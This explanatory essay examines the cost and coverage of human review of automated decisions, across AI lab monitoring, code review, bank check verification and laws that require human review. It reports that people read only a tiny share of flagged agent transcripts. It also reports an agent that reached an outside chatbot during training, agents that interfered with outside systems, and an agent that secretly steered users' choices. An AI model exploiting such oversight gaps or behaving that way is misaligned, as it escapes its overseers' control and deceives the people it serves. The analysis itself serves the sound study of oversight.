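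Weak demand could also explain part of the pattern. In four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found more new apps but no increase in total use in the first three months after launch. A developer who doubts that anyone wants a program may never release it, even if a reviewer is available.

Surveys give a more favourable picture of how carefully people check. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 89% of developers said they check whether AI comments on the changes they review are valid. Between 39% and 46% used AI to draft review comments that a person then handled, and 13% to 23% let AI produce them autonomously. These figures are self-reported, and people tend to report the habits they think they should have. A "check" could be anything from a glance at the highlighted line to a full test. The 89% figure also covers only how people treat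 AI comments, so it is weak evidence of how closely they read AI code that nobody has commented on.

Interviews for the same survey suggest that developers use AI for review because the volume of changes is growing. That fits the software company's record, where automated review spread after output began to rise.

### What people examine at AI laboratories

The companies that develop AI also use it heavily. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude writes more than 90% of the code merged at Anthropic, the company that develops it. Most of the researchers work at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. They use "handoff" to mean passing AI research to AI agents until no person directs, reviews or approves it.

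Pistillo and colleagues estimate that people review less than 0.01% of what these agents do inside the companies. They derived this percentage from counts of transcripts, the records of what an agent did in one session, which OpenAI calls trajectories. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes the percentage itself.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions that AI monitors covered | tens of millions in five months | 50 to 100 million a week (inferred) |
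| Sessions flagged or escalated | about 1,000 | about 100,000 a week |
| Sessions that people reviewed | about 1,000 | about 50 a week |
| Share that people reviewed | 0.001% to 0.01% | 0.00005% to 0.0001% |

According to IT Brief UK's account of OpenAI's disclosure, about 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts and went to safety and security staff. That is 0.01% if the total was 10 million conversations, or 0.001% if it was 100 million. Many of the alerts came from employees deliberately provoking the system to test it, so the share of ordinary work that reached a person was even lower.

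Anthropic reports that its monitors flag about 100,000 agent transcripts a week, or one or two in every thousand. Other AI systems filter and summarise the flagged transcripts, and people then read 50 of them, or one in 2,000. Anthropic doesn't report the total number of sessions, but the flagging rate implies 50 to 100 million a week. The share in the table is the 50 transcripts people read divided by that total. It covers only Anthropic's most-used internal platform.

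These figures cover only safety monitoring, in which a specialist looks for sabotage or other misconduct. They leave out engineers who read what their own agents produce, so the share of agent work that some person has looked at is higher, perhaps much higher. Nobody has published that share.

The laboratories practise an extreme form of selective review, which works only if the flags catch the dangerous cases. OpenAI offers some evidence that they do, saying its monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately, as well as some they had not. But employees can report only what they notice, and the monitor may miss the same subtle cases. Pistillo and colleagues say that Anthropic has not extensively evaluated its summaries or the human review that follows them.

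Wages can't explain why people read as few as 50 transcripts. If each transcript takes 15 minutes, reading ten times as many would occupy about three people. Reading all 100,000 flagged transcripts would take 625 people, a serious expense, and reading all 50 million sessions would take more than 300,000. At the largest scale, no company could hire enough people at any wage. Pistillo and colleagues cite OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, a famous problem in mathematics. About 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours, and a person reading full time would need roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years to read the text they generated. A computer verified the resulting proof, so nobody had to read all of it.

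### Waiting as a separate cost

Work also stops while it waits for human review. Pistillo and colleagues quote an Anthropic statement that "Claude sessions amount to around 80% idly waiting for human input". In an hour-long session, the AI would work for about 12 minutes and wait for about 48. An infinitely fast AI would shorten the session only to about 48 minutes, while removing the waits would shorten it to about 12.

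The 80% figure overstates the delay that review causes, because it also includes time when people are giving instructions, answering questions, or away at lunch. Waiting adds little computing cost, since AI companies charge by the token, and an engineer can run several sessions at once. The delay matters when other work can't continue until someone approves the result.

Suppose one engineer reviews a team's code changes. A review takes her 15 minutes on average and costs $22.50 in wages, and she does other work when there is nothing to review. Each hour a change waits holds up work worth $20 to the company. If changes arrive at random and reviews vary in length, the average time to approval in hours is 1 / (4 − changes per hour), by the standard formula for a single queue.

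| Changes per hour | Wages per change | Average time to approval | Cost of delay per change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | $22.50 | 29 minutes | $9.52 |
| 3.0 | $22.50 | 1 hour | $20.00 |
| 3.8 | $22.50 | 5 hours | $100.00 |

When the workload doubles from 1.9 to 3.8 changes an hour, the wages per change stay the same but the cost of delay rises more than tenfold. Dropping review would then save $122.50 per change, with over 80% of the saving coming from avoided delay. Halving the reviewer's wage would not much change the company's decision about whether to keep review.

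Instead of dropping review, a company could have a second engineer share the queue, which would cut the average time to approval from five hours to about 19 minutes. Even if she did no other work, she would add about $24 in pay to each change and save more than $90 in delay. A company in this position should hire her if it can find someone who knows the code well enough. When such people are scarce, delay pushes companies to remove review, and the software company may have been in that position.

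The value of time also differs greatly between decisions. A shopper loses very little if a refund takes five more hours, so the clerk's wage is still most of the cost of checking it. AI laboratories lose much more from a delay because, Pistillo and colleagues argue, they expect an early lead to grow into a lasting one. For them, faster AI increases the pressure on human review even if computation doesn't get cheaper, because the same reviewers have more work to check.

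A company can also avoid the wait by letting the agent continue and having a person review its actions later, but this adds risk. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, an agent in a training run found a way to reach an outside chatbot. A monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to look at it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. A large incident could also overwhelm the reviewers. At 50 transcripts a week, 5,000 flags would take almost two years to clear, although Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that staff could work faster in an emergency.

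### Review in name only

A company under pressure to cut review costs can keep its reviewers but let them check less. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that current AI agents encourage this. An agent repeatedly asks its user for permission to continue, and after enough requests people stop paying attention to what they approve, a problem known as approval fatigue. The user also wants to finish the task, which conflicts with looking for reasons to stop the agent.

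Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers also took shortcuts, treating an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it would do and assuming that code was correct if it passed its tests. Like *The Institutional Window*, they warn that reviewers' skills fade as the machine does more of the work. If companies train new agents on careless approvals, the agents may learn to repeat mistakes that reviewers approved.

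Approval fatigue lowers the detection probability d while coverage f stays at 100%. If the refund clerk approves each claim in six seconds, the check costs five cents instead of $1.50 and catches almost nothing. As with the shorter checks in Lijo's model, counting reviewed claims won't show the drop in detection.

Mitchell and colleagues want developers to add pauses at important moments, and employers to rotate reviewers and preserve their skills. These measures would slow review, so a company trying to avoid delay has a reason to resist them. Their paper is a position statement that draws on other people's studies, many about older kinds of automation, and it doesn't measure how often reviewers approve decisions without really checking them.

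Formal approval may not mean much in research decisions either. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option their AI agent had secretly been told to favour. They don't say how often people would have chosen it without the agent's influence, so the size of the effect is unclear.

### Oversight that companies have kept or restored

In 2026, AI agents from several companies broke into or interfered with outside computer systems. OpenAI and Anthropic then paused some of their training or testing and strengthened their controls. In November, Anthropic told investors that it was considering requiring "human review and approval of certain decisions" as its agents do more of its research. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic hasn't specified which decisions.

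Companies that accept such delays are not removing people as fast as they can. An incident can change the value of a check without changing its cost. Suppose the refund company believes its AI gets 0.2% of claims wrong. If a clerk catches 70% of errors, and each error loses $200, of which the company bears 40%, a check costs $1.50 and saves the company 11 cents on average. If an incident reveals that the true error rate is 3%, the check saves $1.68, and the company gains by bringing the clerk back.

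Most of the known responses, such as pausing a training run or improving a monitor, are oversight of a whole system, so the cost-share argument doesn't apply to them. They also aren't evidence that people started reading more of the agents' work. The laboratories publish their review rates irregularly and by different measures, so a before-and-after comparison isn't possible.

People also still make the largest decisions at these laboratories, including whether to release a model. The cost-share argument favors keeping human review here, because the decisions are few and each involves a great deal of money. A review that takes $10,000 of senior staff time would add 0.01% to the cost of a $100 million training run. Pistillo and colleagues nevertheless expect companies to begin delegating such decisions. They note that Claude now "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research work, up from less than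 1% in February 2026, although people still supervise and approve the results of that work.

### Why the records can't settle the cause

No company publishes all three of these measures for the same work: the cost of its reviews, the share of decisions they cover, and the errors they miss. The study by He and colleagues comes closest, but it has no figures for reviewers' wages or for faults that customers found. The laboratories' figures cover a narrow kind of review and don't include its cost.

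Without all three, nobody can tell whether coverage fell because the AI became more accurate, because the company bears too little of the loss from errors, or because it couldn't find enough reviewers. Customers would have much more reason to complain in the last two cases than in the first.

Yin and colleagues propose planting mistakes to keep reviewers alert. Planted mistakes could also measure how many errors the whole process misses. American regulators already require similar tests in other fields. Airport screeners see images of fictitious weapons among the real bags, and medical laboratories must analyse samples whose contents the regulator already knows. Pistillo and colleagues propose the same for AI companies, with faults planted across all agent activity so that the result includes the cases nobody reviews. Apollo Research has run such tests on the AI monitors at Anthropic and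 OpenAI, but Pistillo and colleagues report that nobody has published such a test of the people who review what the monitors flag.

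## Bank checks and legal duties: review dropped and review required

Software companies and AI laboratories rarely publish what their reviews cost, how many decisions the reviews cover or how many errors they miss. An American bank gave rough figures for all three in a 1980s lawsuit, after a customer complained that nobody at the bank had looked at the signatures on the customer's checks.

Machines can sort, route and pay a check using only the line of magnetic ink that identifies the bank, the account and the amount, so nobody has to look at the signature any longer. Clerks used to compare signatures with the customer's sample on file. Humphrey and Hunt (2012), in *Getting Rid of Paper*, write that banks now commonly do so only for high-value checks or suspicious accounts.

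### The Zapata case

Rhode Island Hospital Trust National Bank examined each check by hand until about 1981. After that, it examined every signature on checks for more than $1,000. For checks between $100 and $1,000, it examined a signature if it had a reason for suspicion, such as a customer's warning or an account without enough money. It also examined a random 1% of the other checks in that range. These details come from Judge Stephen Breyer's opinion for the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, in *Rhode Island Hospital Trust National Bank v. Zapata Corporation* (1988).

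In early 1985, a Zapata employee stole blank checks from the company and forged a large number of them, almost all for $150 to $800. The bank paid them from March to July. Its statements to Zapata showed the forgeries from early April, but nobody at Zapata read the statements closely until July. By then the bank had paid out $109,247.16.

The Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that American states adopt as their own statutes, normally makes a bank repay a customer for forged checks. Under the version then in force, a customer who failed to examine its statements lost the right to repayment for later forgeries by the same person, starting 14 days after the first statement that showed one. The bank therefore owed Zapata for checks paid before April 25. To recover the money for later checks, Zapata had to prove that the bank had not used "ordinary care". It argued that a bank takes no care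 at all over a check that nobody examines.

The bank saved about $125,000 a year by no longer examining every check, a figure that Zapata accepted. Forgeries missed under the old system had cost the bank $10,000 to $15,000 a year. A vice-president's feasibility study predicted that this loss would stay in the same range if the bank stopped screening 99% of checks under $1,000. An industry consultant testified that the change didn't affect the number of forgeries and that clerks disliked the old work, which he called very tedious and very difficult. Most other banks did the same, usually with a limit of $2,500 or more.

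Breyer ruled for the bank. The Code treated general banking practice as ordinary care unless the customer could prove the practice unreasonable, and Zapata had offered no evidence that it was. Zapata argued that the money the bank saved was irrelevant. Breyer disagreed, because whether a precaution is reasonable often depends on its cost compared with the harm it would prevent. As an example, he wrote that nobody spreads soft nets across the bottom of the Grand Canyon to catch people who fall in. He relied on a 1947 opinion in which Judge Learned Hand weighed the burden of a precaution against the probability of an injury times its gravity.

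Hand's formula has the same form as the condition for review to be worth its cost, which compares the review cost r with q × d × L. But Breyer didn't approve of dropping review altogether. He distinguished the bank's practice from those in earlier cases that customers had won, including one in which the bank examined no checks and another in which it examined none under $5,000.

### Whether the comparison was worth its cost

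The bank's forgery losses would have had to rise by $125,000 a year, to between 9 and 14 times their old level, to cancel the saving from dropping the clerks. That saving would have been the same if the bank's machines had cost ten times more to run, so the case doesn't support the claim that companies drop reviewers because review's share of cost rises.

The $10,000 to $15,000 counts only the bank's losses. Zapata's forger alone took at least seven times that amount, and Zapata had to bear all the losses after April 24. The opinion doesn't divide the $109,247.16 between Zapata and the bank. If the old system would have stopped one such forger a year at the start of the forgeries, the harm it prevented would have come close to its cost. The change clearly saved the bank money. It probably benefited society too, but the evidence for that is weaker, because it rests on the bank's own forecast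 and on an expert whom nobody contradicted.

It also isn't clear that clerks would have noticed the forgeries. If almost all of the forged checks were for $150 to $800, the total implies there were roughly 140 to 730 of them. A random 1% sample would have a 75% chance of including at least one if there were 140, and over a 99% chance if there were 730. Yet the bank stopped paying the checks only after Zapata called, so either its sample happened to miss them all or someone looked at a forged signature and passed it.

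Other evidence points to a low detection probability. BankersOnline's *Check Fraud Prevention Advice from ABA's Check Fraud Task Force*, an undated page from the American Bankers Association's specialists, says signature verification is sometimes unreliable because many counterfeit signatures are very good. The normal review took no more than 15 or 20 seconds. The page puts national volume at about 60 billion checks a year, so reviewing them all at that speed would have occupied 125,000 to 167,000 people full time.

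At an illustrative $10 an hour, 20 seconds of a clerk's time costs 5.6 cents. The most a bank can lose on a forged check is the amount written on it, so examining $1,000 checks pays for itself if it catches more than one forgery in every 18,000 checks. For $2,500 checks, one in 45,000 is enough. Reviewing only checks above a set amount is therefore a cheap form of selective review, because the bank can read the possible loss from the check itself. In BankersOnline's *Check Review Threshold*, an adviser reports seeing thresholds from $500 in Kansas and Nebraska to $25,000 to $50,000 in New York City.

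### How the Code came to excuse the banks

Courts had disagreed about whether a bank could use ordinary care without looking at each check. The 1990 revision of the Code settled most of that disagreement. According to the text in the National Consumer Law Center's collection *Uniform Commercial Code Provisions on Checking* (2019), ordinary care means following the reasonable commercial standards that prevail where a business is located. For a bank that processes checks by automated means, those standards "do not require the bank to examine the instrument" if the bank follows its own procedures and these do not differ unreasonably from general banking practice.

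The official comment on the Code rejects earlier decisions that treated a failure to examine signatures as negligence in itself. Its drafters reasoned that when a customer's failure to read its statements has led to a loss, the bank shouldn't have to share that loss merely because it automated its work to handle "the great volume of items at a lower cost to all customers". They argued from the total cost to customers and didn't mention how much of it went to human review.

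Before the revision, a bank that failed to use ordinary care had to bear the whole loss. Now a court divides the loss according to how much each side's failure contributed to it. The customer also has up to 30 days, instead of 14, to report a forgery before losing claims for later ones by the same person. The D.C. Council's published notes on the local version attribute the longer period to the huge increase in the number of checks. After a year, the customer can't recover anything from the bank, even if the bank was careless.

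These rules give the bank a reason to look for the first forgery in a series, since it normally bears that loss. For later forgeries, the fraction of the loss that the bank bears, b, falls towards zero if the customer doesn't read its statements. The rules put the loss on whoever can prevent it at the lowest cost, and for a repeated forgery that is usually the customer, who knows which checks it wrote.

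But a standard based on what other banks do can loosen by itself. Each bank that raises its limit makes a higher limit more normal, and a bank that keeps examining small checks gains no legal protection by doing so. The text's only safeguard against this is that customers may still prove that a bank's procedures are unreasonable, arbitrary or unfair.

In *Levy Baldante Finney & Rubenstein v. Wells Fargo* (Superior Court of Pennsylvania, 2018), a man had used a cash machine 29 times to deposit checks made out to somebody else, which he endorsed in his own name. Wells Fargo admitted that it didn't compare the endorsement with the payee's name on any check under $50,000 deposited that way. Judge Bowes agreed that the law firm that owned the checks should lose, because its controller could have seen the endorsements online. She nevertheless wrote that banks without minimal safeguards against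 such deposits fail to exercise ordinary care. Her opinion isn't binding, and it concerns endorsements at the bank that takes the deposit, not the signature of the person who wrote the check. Wells Fargo's $50,000 limit was far above the $1,000 limit of three decades earlier.

### Check fraud since then

The number of checks that the Federal Reserve processes dropped by 82% in 30 years, but check fraud more than doubled after 2020, according to Treasury figures cited in Wells's *Fighting Payments Fraud* (2025). *Paper Chase* (2025), from the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, reports a nearly fourfold rise in real or attempted check fraud since the pandemic. The average check also grew, from $1,772 in late 2018 to $2,830 in early 2025, which makes checks more worth stealing.

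The end of routine signature comparison probably did not cause the surge in check fraud, which came 35 years after most banks had given the practice up in the mid-1980s. The methods used in the new fraud also make that cause unlikely. *Washed Away*, a law review post by Quina, describes how thieves steal checks from the mail and wash off the ink with household chemicals. They change the payee and the amount but leave the signature, so a clerk who compared it with the sample would find a match. In one federal case that Quina discusses, a fraudster altered an image of a real check on a computer and printed it on blank check paper. The printed check carried a copy of the real signature and would probably have passed an ordinary inspection.

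Banks now rely on tests that don't involve signatures. One is Positive Pay, a service in which a business sends its bank a list of the checks it has issued, and the bank pays only those that match by number, date and amount. It would have stopped Zapata's employee at her first check, which the company hadn't issued. Quina notes that many businesses don't use the service because of its cost and paperwork. Software can also search check images for signs of tampering. Federal Reserve Financial Services' *2026 Risk Officer Report* (2026) draws on a survey of risk officers at more than 400 American financial institutions, 63% of which had seen attempted check fraud. The officers named AI image analysis and Positive Pay among the remedies, but also manual review and staff training.

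Human review of checks has survived for 40 years as a minor part of a mostly automatic system. Banks didn't bring back full examination when the number of checks fell, even though it would have taken far fewer clerks than before. The condition for review to pay predicts this, because it compares the cost and benefit of examining one check and doesn't depend on volume.

Humphrey and Hunt report that the Federal Reserve's processing cost per check fell by over 70% after a 2003 law let banks exchange images of checks instead of paper. Most banks had stopped examining small checks long before then, so this fall in machine costs can't explain why they stopped.

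### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A signature clerk looked for fraud by strangers, not for errors by the machine that read the magnetic line. The machine made few errors that the signature could have revealed. A person who reviews an AI decision is looking for errors by the system that made it. When banks dropped the clerk, they lost a defence against forgers but still understood how their machine behaved. A firm that drops the reviewer of an AI system also loses its main way of noticing that the system has changed.

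Banks also knew what a bad check looked like. The law names the main types, including forged, altered and counterfeit checks, and centuries of court cases have established who pays for each. Even known types of fraud can change once criminals find a method that a test can't detect, as the rise of check washing shows. AI errors have no such settled list, and a new model may introduce new types.

Another difference is that a bank can estimate the possible loss from a check before deciding whether to review it. A forged check for $800 costs somebody about $800. Some AI decisions, such as refunds, are similar. But a refusal of medical treatment, a dismissal or a fault in a program can do harm unrelated to any amount in the file, so a firm can't sort such decisions by possible loss as easily as a bank sorts checks.

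The banks' customers served as unpaid second reviewers. Each customer received a list of its payments that it could compare with its own records, and the Code penalized those who didn't. Most people affected by AI decisions have no comparable way to check them. A shopper will notice if a company wrongly refuses a refund, but a job applicant rejected by software usually can't tell whether the decision was a mistake. Without customers who can spot errors, the feasibility study's forecast of constant losses would be much harder to believe, because nobody would report them.

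The case is therefore a good precedent for short, reversible decisions with a known price, where the affected person sees the result. For other decisions, it mainly shows how courts and lawmakers may reason once an industry has stopped checking.

### Laws that require a person

Some legislatures have instead required human review for particular decisions. Such a law can protect reviewers from competition if it covers all competing firms and specifies in enough detail what the review must contain. Three rules differ on both points.

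Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies that build "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the temptation to over-rely on it, override its output and stop it. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A 2026 amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for systems with listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

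The Act doesn't specify how long a review must take, and for most systems it doesn't require a person to examine each decision. A bank could comply by having trained staff who watch a credit-scoring system and can intervene. The strictest rule covers systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anybody acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. Ordinary refund claims aren't on the high-risk list, so the Act wouldn't require a company to keep a clerk to review them.

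A rival can't avoid the Act by moving abroad if its system's output is used in the EU, which rules out the most obvious way to undercut a European firm in its home market. But a European bank that also lends elsewhere still has costs there that its foreign competitors don't have.

**California's rule on firing.** On September 30, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, which takes effect on July 1, 2027. According to National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’*, an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or fire a worker, and if it relies primarily on one, a person must corroborate the decision using the data behind the system's output or other evidence, such as personnel files or interviews with witnesses. If that person can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may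 not use it. The worker must also receive written notice that a person reviewed the decision.

The law doesn't set a review time or a standard of competence for reviewers, but it does specify their task and the evidence for it. It doesn't define "primarily", so employers have a reason to claim that the system was only one factor. But once someone shows that an employer used such a system, the employer must prove either that it didn't primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules.

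The civil penalty is $500 per violation. If a manager who costs $60 an hour needs half an hour to corroborate a dismissal, the work costs $30. If the penalty were the only risk, skipping that work would save money whenever the chance of a citation was below 6%. But public prosecutors can also sue for punitive damages, and although workers can't sue directly under the Act, lawyers expect them to try to enforce it through another California statute.

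Competitors can avoid this law more easily than the EU's. A broader version, which Newsom vetoed in 2025, would have covered independent contractors and nearly all employment decisions, including hiring, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. The new law covers neither contractors nor hiring. A delivery company that uses contractors can therefore let software drop a driver without any review, while a rival with employees can't. Unionised firms can also opt out if their collective agreement explicitly waives the rules and protects workers against algorithmic discrimination. Employers in other states have no such duty, although ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026) reports similar bills in a few of them.

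**Clinicians and insurance denials.** Since January 1, 2025, California's Physicians Make Decisions Act (Senate Bill 1120) has barred health insurers from letting software deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may make that decision, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. A newer law, AB 1979, bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgment, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*.

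Of the three, this rule is the most specific about who must decide and what that person must consider, but like the others, it doesn't specify how long the review must take. It also has a large gap in coverage because many American employers pay for their workers' care themselves and hire an insurer only to run the plan. Federal law largely shields these self-funded plans from state insurance rules, so they can compete for the same employers without this duty.

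| Rule | Applies from | Minutes | Competence | What the person must do | Who can avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | December 2027 and August 2028 | None | Training and authority | Be able to understand, override and stop the system | Firms whose systems have no users or effects in the EU |
| California SB 947 | July 2027 | None | None | Corroborate the output with evidence | Firms that use contractors, employers in other states |
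| California SB 1120 | January 2025 | None | Licensed clinician competent in the issue | Consider the patient's history and the doctor's recommendation | Most self-funded employer plans |

### Reviews that lasted 1.2 seconds

A law can require a professional's decision without requiring any particular amount of work. Many US states required a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejected it on medical grounds. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, a 2023 ProPublica investigation based on internal documents and interviews with former employees, described how one health insurer handled these reviews. Cigna's software compared the diagnosis on each claim with the tests and procedures the company accepted for it. Claims that didn't match went in batches to a company doctor, who signed the denials. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors rejected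 more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

At that speed, all 300,000 decisions took about 100 hours. At three minutes each, the time the refund clerk needs, they would have taken 15,000 hours. If a doctor costs $150 an hour, the difference is about $2.2 million. An insurer that reads its claims properly would have to pay that, while a rival that signs them in batches would not, although both could show a doctor's name on every denial. The duty kept insurers from leaving the doctor out, but they were still under competitive pressure and could save money by giving her less time.

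Cigna has said the system speeds up payment of routine claims and doesn't deny anybody care, because these reviews happen after treatment. Software that matches codes from a list is also simpler than a modern AI model, and its mistakes may be easier to predict. Some of the 300,000 denials were surely right. But a doctor can't consider a patient's history in 1.2 seconds, so the time records alone show that she only approved what the software had already decided.

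A bank that misses a forgery usually has to repay the customer, at least for the first checks in a series, but an insurer that wrongly rejects a $200 claim keeps the $200 unless the patient appeals. In one document, Cigna estimated that about 5% of patients would appeal. On those figures, the insurer gains about $190 from the average mistake, so b is negative in the notation used for the refund firm. Careful review would therefore be unprofitable even if a doctor's time were free, unless the insurer faced a penalty or a lawsuit.

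California's newer rule would make 1.2-second reviews hard to defend, since it requires the clinician to consider the individual patient. Regulators would still have to find out about such reviews, and in Cigna's case the documents reached the public through journalists. Requiring insurers to report how long their reviewers spend on each claim would reveal the shortest reviews at little cost. A legal minimum of, say, three minutes would be cruder, because a reviewer can leave a file open while doing something else. The useful length of a review also changes with the error rate in Lijo's search model, so any fixed minimum will be too long for some decisions and too short for others.
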